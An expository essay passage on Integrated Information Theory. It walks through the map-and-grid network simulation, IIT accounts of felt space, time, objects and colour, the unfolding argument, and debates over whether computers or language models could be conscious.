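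IIT's supporters can answer that question with predictions, such as that Φ should be high in waking and dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. Researchers have tested this indirectly by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring the complexity of the brain's response. Albantakis and colleagues report that complexity measures inspired by IIT have distinguished conscious from unconscious people. This result matters for patients who cannot respond, but the measures do not calculate φ, and the finding that conscious brains respond in complex ways is also compatible with other theories.

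A more distinctive prediction of IIT is that silent neurons in the main complex can contribute to experience, but disabled neurons, which cannot fire, cannot. Albantakis and colleagues simulated a complex of five units with a Φ of 22.26. Switching one unit off lowered Φ somewhat, while disabling it, by fixing it in the off state, shrank the complex to four units and lowered Φ to 3.35. The same units were on and off in both cases, so a theory that ties experience to activity alone predicts no difference.

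A theory that makes such a prediction is hard to dismiss as pseudoscience, but the prediction would be difficult to test cleanly. If disabling silent neurons changes what a person reports, then activity has changed somewhere in the brain, and a rival theory can attribute the different report to that change. If activity stays the same everywhere, so does the report, and the experimenter cannot tell whether the experience changed.

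## Why space, time and objects feel as they do

In IIT, the shape of the cause-effect structure, rather than a single number such as Φ, has to explain why the night sky looks spread out or why a melody seems to pass. Researchers started with space because we can partly analyse spatial experience by introspection. Tononi and Andrew Haun, another member of the Madison group, published *Why does space feel the way it does?* in 2019. Grasso joined them in 2021 for a smaller demonstration, *Of maps and grids*, which compared two simulated visual systems that do the same job. According to IIT, only one of them has the right causal structure for an experience of space.

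### Two networks that behave alike

Both networks turn a simulated eye until a bright dot sits in the centre of its view. Each has seven receptors, seven central units that stand in for the brain, and four muscle units that pull the eye left or right. Each central unit gets input from one receptor (weight 0.4) and from itself (weight 1). In one network, the grid, each central unit also gets a weak input from the unit on either side (weight 0.075). The other network, the map, lacks these sideways connections but is otherwise identical.

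If a central unit's inputs add up to x, the probability that it will be on at the next step is:

P(on) = x⁵ / (0.63⁵ + x⁵)

An idle unit switches on with a probability of about 0.09 when only its receptor is active. In the grid, one active neighbour raises this to about 0.20, although a neighbour alone almost never switches a unit on. Once on, a unit stays on with a probability of about 0.91 even if its receptor becomes inactive, and the probability is slightly higher if a neighbour is active. Grid units therefore switch on a little faster than map units and switch off a little more slowly.

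These differences hardly affect what the eye does. Grasso and colleagues ran each network 2,000 times with a dot at the edge of its view. Both usually centred the dot within 50 time steps, and their median paths were indistinguishable. In a separate test, each network followed a wandering dot 10,000 times, and the researchers calculated the probability of each muscle state for each active receptor. These probabilities had a correlation of 0.9715 between the two networks. Recording from the central units would not help an experimenter much in telling the networks apart either, since in both networks each unit responds to its own patch of the retina.

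In the causal analysis, the grid's central units form a single complex with 79 distinctions, while the map splits into seven separate units, each with one distinction about itself. Seven of the grid's distinctions belong to single units and 11 to pairs such as AB and AC, which are close enough to share inputs and outputs. A and D are too far apart to form a distinction as a pair. Of the 127 groups that seven units can form, exactly 79 never skip more than one unit in a row.

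This contrast depends on some very weak connections, and the paper predates the 2023 formula for φ. Under that formula, a unit with a strong connection to itself can score higher than any group it belongs to, as one did in the eight-unit network that Marshall, Grasso and others analysed. Someone would have to recalculate this grid to confirm that it still counts as one complex.

### What makes space feel extended

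To connect the grid to the experience of space, Grasso and colleagues start with what an empty visual field is like. It seems to consist of regions of every size, which they call spots. The spots have four properties, each with a counterpart in the grid.

| Property | In spatial experience | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Every spot overlaps itself | A distinction has its cause and its effect over the same units |
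| Inclusion | Every spot contains another or lies inside one | One distinction covers all the units that another covers |
| Connection | Where two spots partly overlap, the overlap is also a spot | A further distinction covers the overlap |
| Fusion | Two overlapping spots together make up a spot | A further distinction covers both and nothing else |

For example, units C, D and E together can have both their cause and their effect over those same three units. In their 2026 chapter *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso and colleagues explain the relations by imagining space without them. A spot that contained no other spots would feel like a point, and a spot inside no larger one would feel like the whole field. Without connection, neighbouring spots would have no definite distance between them, and without fusion, space would feel broken up. Sizes, locations and boundaries follow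 from the same four properties. A randomly wired network with as many units and connections as the grid has none of these properties.

These results come from a simulation interpreted through IIT. Nobody could have measured an experience in it, because it consisted of two networks of 18 units each. The calculation shows that the networks' causal structures differ, but this implies a difference in experience only if IIT is right that an experience is identical to a causal structure. A functionalist, who holds that having an experience is a matter of what a system's states do, can also object that neither network sees anything, since neither can remember the dot, compare it with another or describe it. If so, the two networks cannot show that experience can differ while function stays the same.

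Grasso and colleagues find some support for the theory in the brain. Visual areas at the back of the cortex have dense sideways connections, and damage to them on one side can remove a large part of space from both sight and imagination, often without the patient noticing that anything is missing. The pretectal nuclei, which help control eye movements, have few such connections, and neuroscientists generally think they work unconsciously. This pattern fits the theory, but the two regions also differ in size and in what they connect to, so other theories can explain it too.

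In a companion paper, *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren, Grasso and seven colleagues defend the demand for more than a functional explanation. They accept that scientific explanations must be objective but deny that what is explained must be objective too. In their example, dozens of dashed ovals flash at once on a dark screen, and a viewer sees ovals everywhere but cannot report where each one was. Some researchers conclude from such experiments that we experience only the few items we can report, and that the apparent richness is an illusion.

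Ellia and colleagues reply that we trust reports only because conscious people can usually describe what they experience, so people may see more than they can report. This means we can't conclude that the extra detail was an illusion just because viewers can't report it, but it doesn't show that they saw it, since their conviction that they did is also a report.

### From space to time, objects and colour

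Renzo Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi applied the method to time in a 2025 paper in *iScience*. According to IIT, each experience is a brief snapshot, so the sense that a melody has been going on must lie within the snapshot. William James distinguished this feeling of succession from a succession of feelings.

According to the 2026 chapter, felt time consists of moments, which include, connect and fuse much as spots do. The one structural difference is direction. A spatial distinction has its cause and effect over the same units, but a temporal distinction has its cause nearer the "now" end of a row of units and its effect nearer the "then" end. For example, in a row whose connections run one way, the group CDE might have its cause over D and E and its effect over C and D. If one moment's effect overlaps another's cause, we feel one as coming before the other.

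A purely one-way row could not be a complex by itself, because a system has a φ of zero if any part of it sends nothing back. On this account, the row must therefore belong to a larger complex. The chapter suggests early auditory cortex as a likely place to find one.

Objects require a hierarchy. A reader sees a letter on the page both as a particular "s" and as an example of the letter S, which can take other shapes. Grasso and colleagues call the particular arrangement of features a configuration and the general type a concept. In their proposed circuit, some units respond when several features occur together, and others respond to any one of several configurations. They describe this account as "still under development", and Grasso and Tononi are preparing a separate paper on it.

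The chapter proposes tests of IIT's accounts of space, time and objects. When damage to the visual cortex leaves a blind patch, IIT predicts that the space around the patch will warp, as if someone had sewn the surrounding regions together. The INTREPID collaboration is testing this prediction in a comparison of IIT with predictive processing, which Grasso once tried to merge with IIT. Changing the connections in the relevant circuit should make time seem to pass faster or slower, regardless of the neurons' activity. Damage to high-level visual areas should stop a person from seeing a thing as a particular object, though they would still see its features. Clinical cases already suggest this, but any theory in which the brain assembles objects from features would predict the same. The warping test is more informative because its prediction is less obvious.

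Colour is harder to explain, since we find no parts in redness when we introspect. IIT researchers propose working backwards from small clusters of densely connected neurons, whose causal structures they call kernels. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) suggest testing the theory against people's judgements of how similar colours look, which the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others have collected in large numbers. If the kernels for red and orange were more alike than those for red and blue, that would support the theory.

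The first obstacle is that IIT 4.0 has no established measure of how alike two Φ-structures are, so Hendren and colleagues propose borrowing one from Tsuchiya's field. The second is that they plan to search the kernels for whichever pattern reproduces the similarity judgements, and a sufficiently complicated structure may contain such a pattern by chance. Researchers could guard against this by finding the pattern with one set of colours and testing it on another. Hendren and colleagues concede that the colour kernel is only a placeholder for now.

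### The unfolding argument

*Of maps and grids* predicts that if we reconnected the receptors to the central units in random order, and rearranged the connections to the muscles to compensate, either network would fixate about as well as before. In the grid, however, neighbouring units would respond to distant parts of the retina, so a dot moving smoothly across the retina would seem to jump between random places.

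This would be hard to confirm in a person. If the rewiring also compensated for the connections that control speech, the person would still describe a smoothly moving dot. If it didn't, the person might well report jumps, but a functionalist would expect that too.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument against IIT. Over any fixed period, a network without feedback can give the same outputs for the same inputs as a network with feedback. We can build it by copying every unit of the original once for each time step and letting each set of copies feed only the next set. Unfolding the grid in this way for 50 steps takes 350 central units instead of seven. Like the one-way row, the unfolded network has a φ of zero. Since it responds exactly as the original does, no behavioural experiment could show that one is conscious and the other is not.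 *When philosophical nuance matters* explains that the argument's proponents conclude theories such as IIT are either false or outside science.

IIT's supporters accept that such pairs exist. Tononi and Christof Koch had already used one as an illustration, according to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticises their view. Supporters reply that we should start with humans, who know from their own case that they are conscious and can tell us when an experience changes. If IIT explains human experience well, including why space feels extended, we can then apply it to systems whose behaviour we do not know how to interpret. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) likewise holds that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains consciousness in humans.

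Grasso, Hendren and Tononi also say that it would count against IIT if changing the causal structure did not change the experience when activity and behaviour were comparable. This prediction is as hard to test cleanly as the one about disabled neurons.

The unfolding argument does not establish functionalism, because if behavioural experiments cannot show that the unfolded network lacks experience, they also cannot show that it has any. To conclude that the two networks are alike in experience, a functionalist needs a further principle, such as that science should not posit differences that no experiment could detect. A supporter of IIT can refuse to apply that principle to experience, which each of us knows in our own case. But a person's unfolded twin would also claim to know its own experience, so the claim cannot persuade anyone else.

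### Experience and computers

Several papers that list Grasso as an author apply IIT's separation of experience from behaviour to machines. Ellia and colleagues remark that a well-equipped robot could do better on a neurological examination than many conscious patients, but that this would be a poor reason to think it more conscious than they are. The 2026 chapter proposes judging whether artifacts are conscious by their physical substrate rather than their intelligence or behaviour.

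Hendren and colleagues put such judgements last in IIT's method, after tests on people who can report their experiences. They leave the details to another 2026 paper, *The Rosetta Stone and levels of principled inference to the experience of another mind*, by Robinson, Tononi, Tsuchiya and Grasso. The Rosetta Stone stands for the problem of translating between physical, experienced and reported descriptions of the same experience.

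In 2015, Tononi and Koch made the stronger claim that a digital simulation of a human brain would not be conscious. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) supports this claim with worked examples. Koch and Tononi are among its seven authors, but Grasso is not. In one example, four logic gates form a complex with many distinctions and relations. A simple computer of 117 gates simulates them perfectly, but as a whole it has a φ of zero and breaks up into small fragments. The fragments' causal structures would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

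Grasso did co-write the free-will essay, *Only what exists can cause*, with five others, and its current version repeats this example. The essay concludes that a computer simulating a brain would not exist as a single entity and so could not cause anything. Grasso has therefore endorsed a strong claim about computers, although the demonstration behind it is other people's work.

The example covers one very simple design, and nobody can calculate φ for a processor with billions of transistors. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says only that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts, whatever its software. It adds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT's objection applies to the way conventional computers are built, not to artificial systems in general.

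Functionalists have a good answer to the claim that a simulation merely imitates. A simulated leaf makes no sugar, because making sugar requires the actual chemistry, but *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that consciousness may instead depend on how a system's variables respond when someone intervenes on them. If so, a computer may really have that organisation. Changing the stored value for one simulated neuron would change the values for others, just as changing one neuron's activity in the brain would affect others. Under IIT, groups of gates can also count as units, but only if they pass the theory's tests of irreducibility, which a functionalist has no reason to accept.

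The simulation also raises a problem about our own testimony, because it would produce everything its human original says about consciousness, including any papers on IIT. If a system with no experience can produce those sentences, it is unclear why we need experience to explain ours. The free-will essay implies that a conscious complex causes the words in a person, while many separate parts cause them in a computer. On this answer, experience has a causal role, but people would say the same things without it.

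Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much depends on this choice of theory. Their model combines evidence about a system with the weight a person gives to behaviour, computation, causal structure and two broader levels of description. Its illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating this as an established range, because the spread comes as much from which level a person thinks matters as from how they interpret the evidence.
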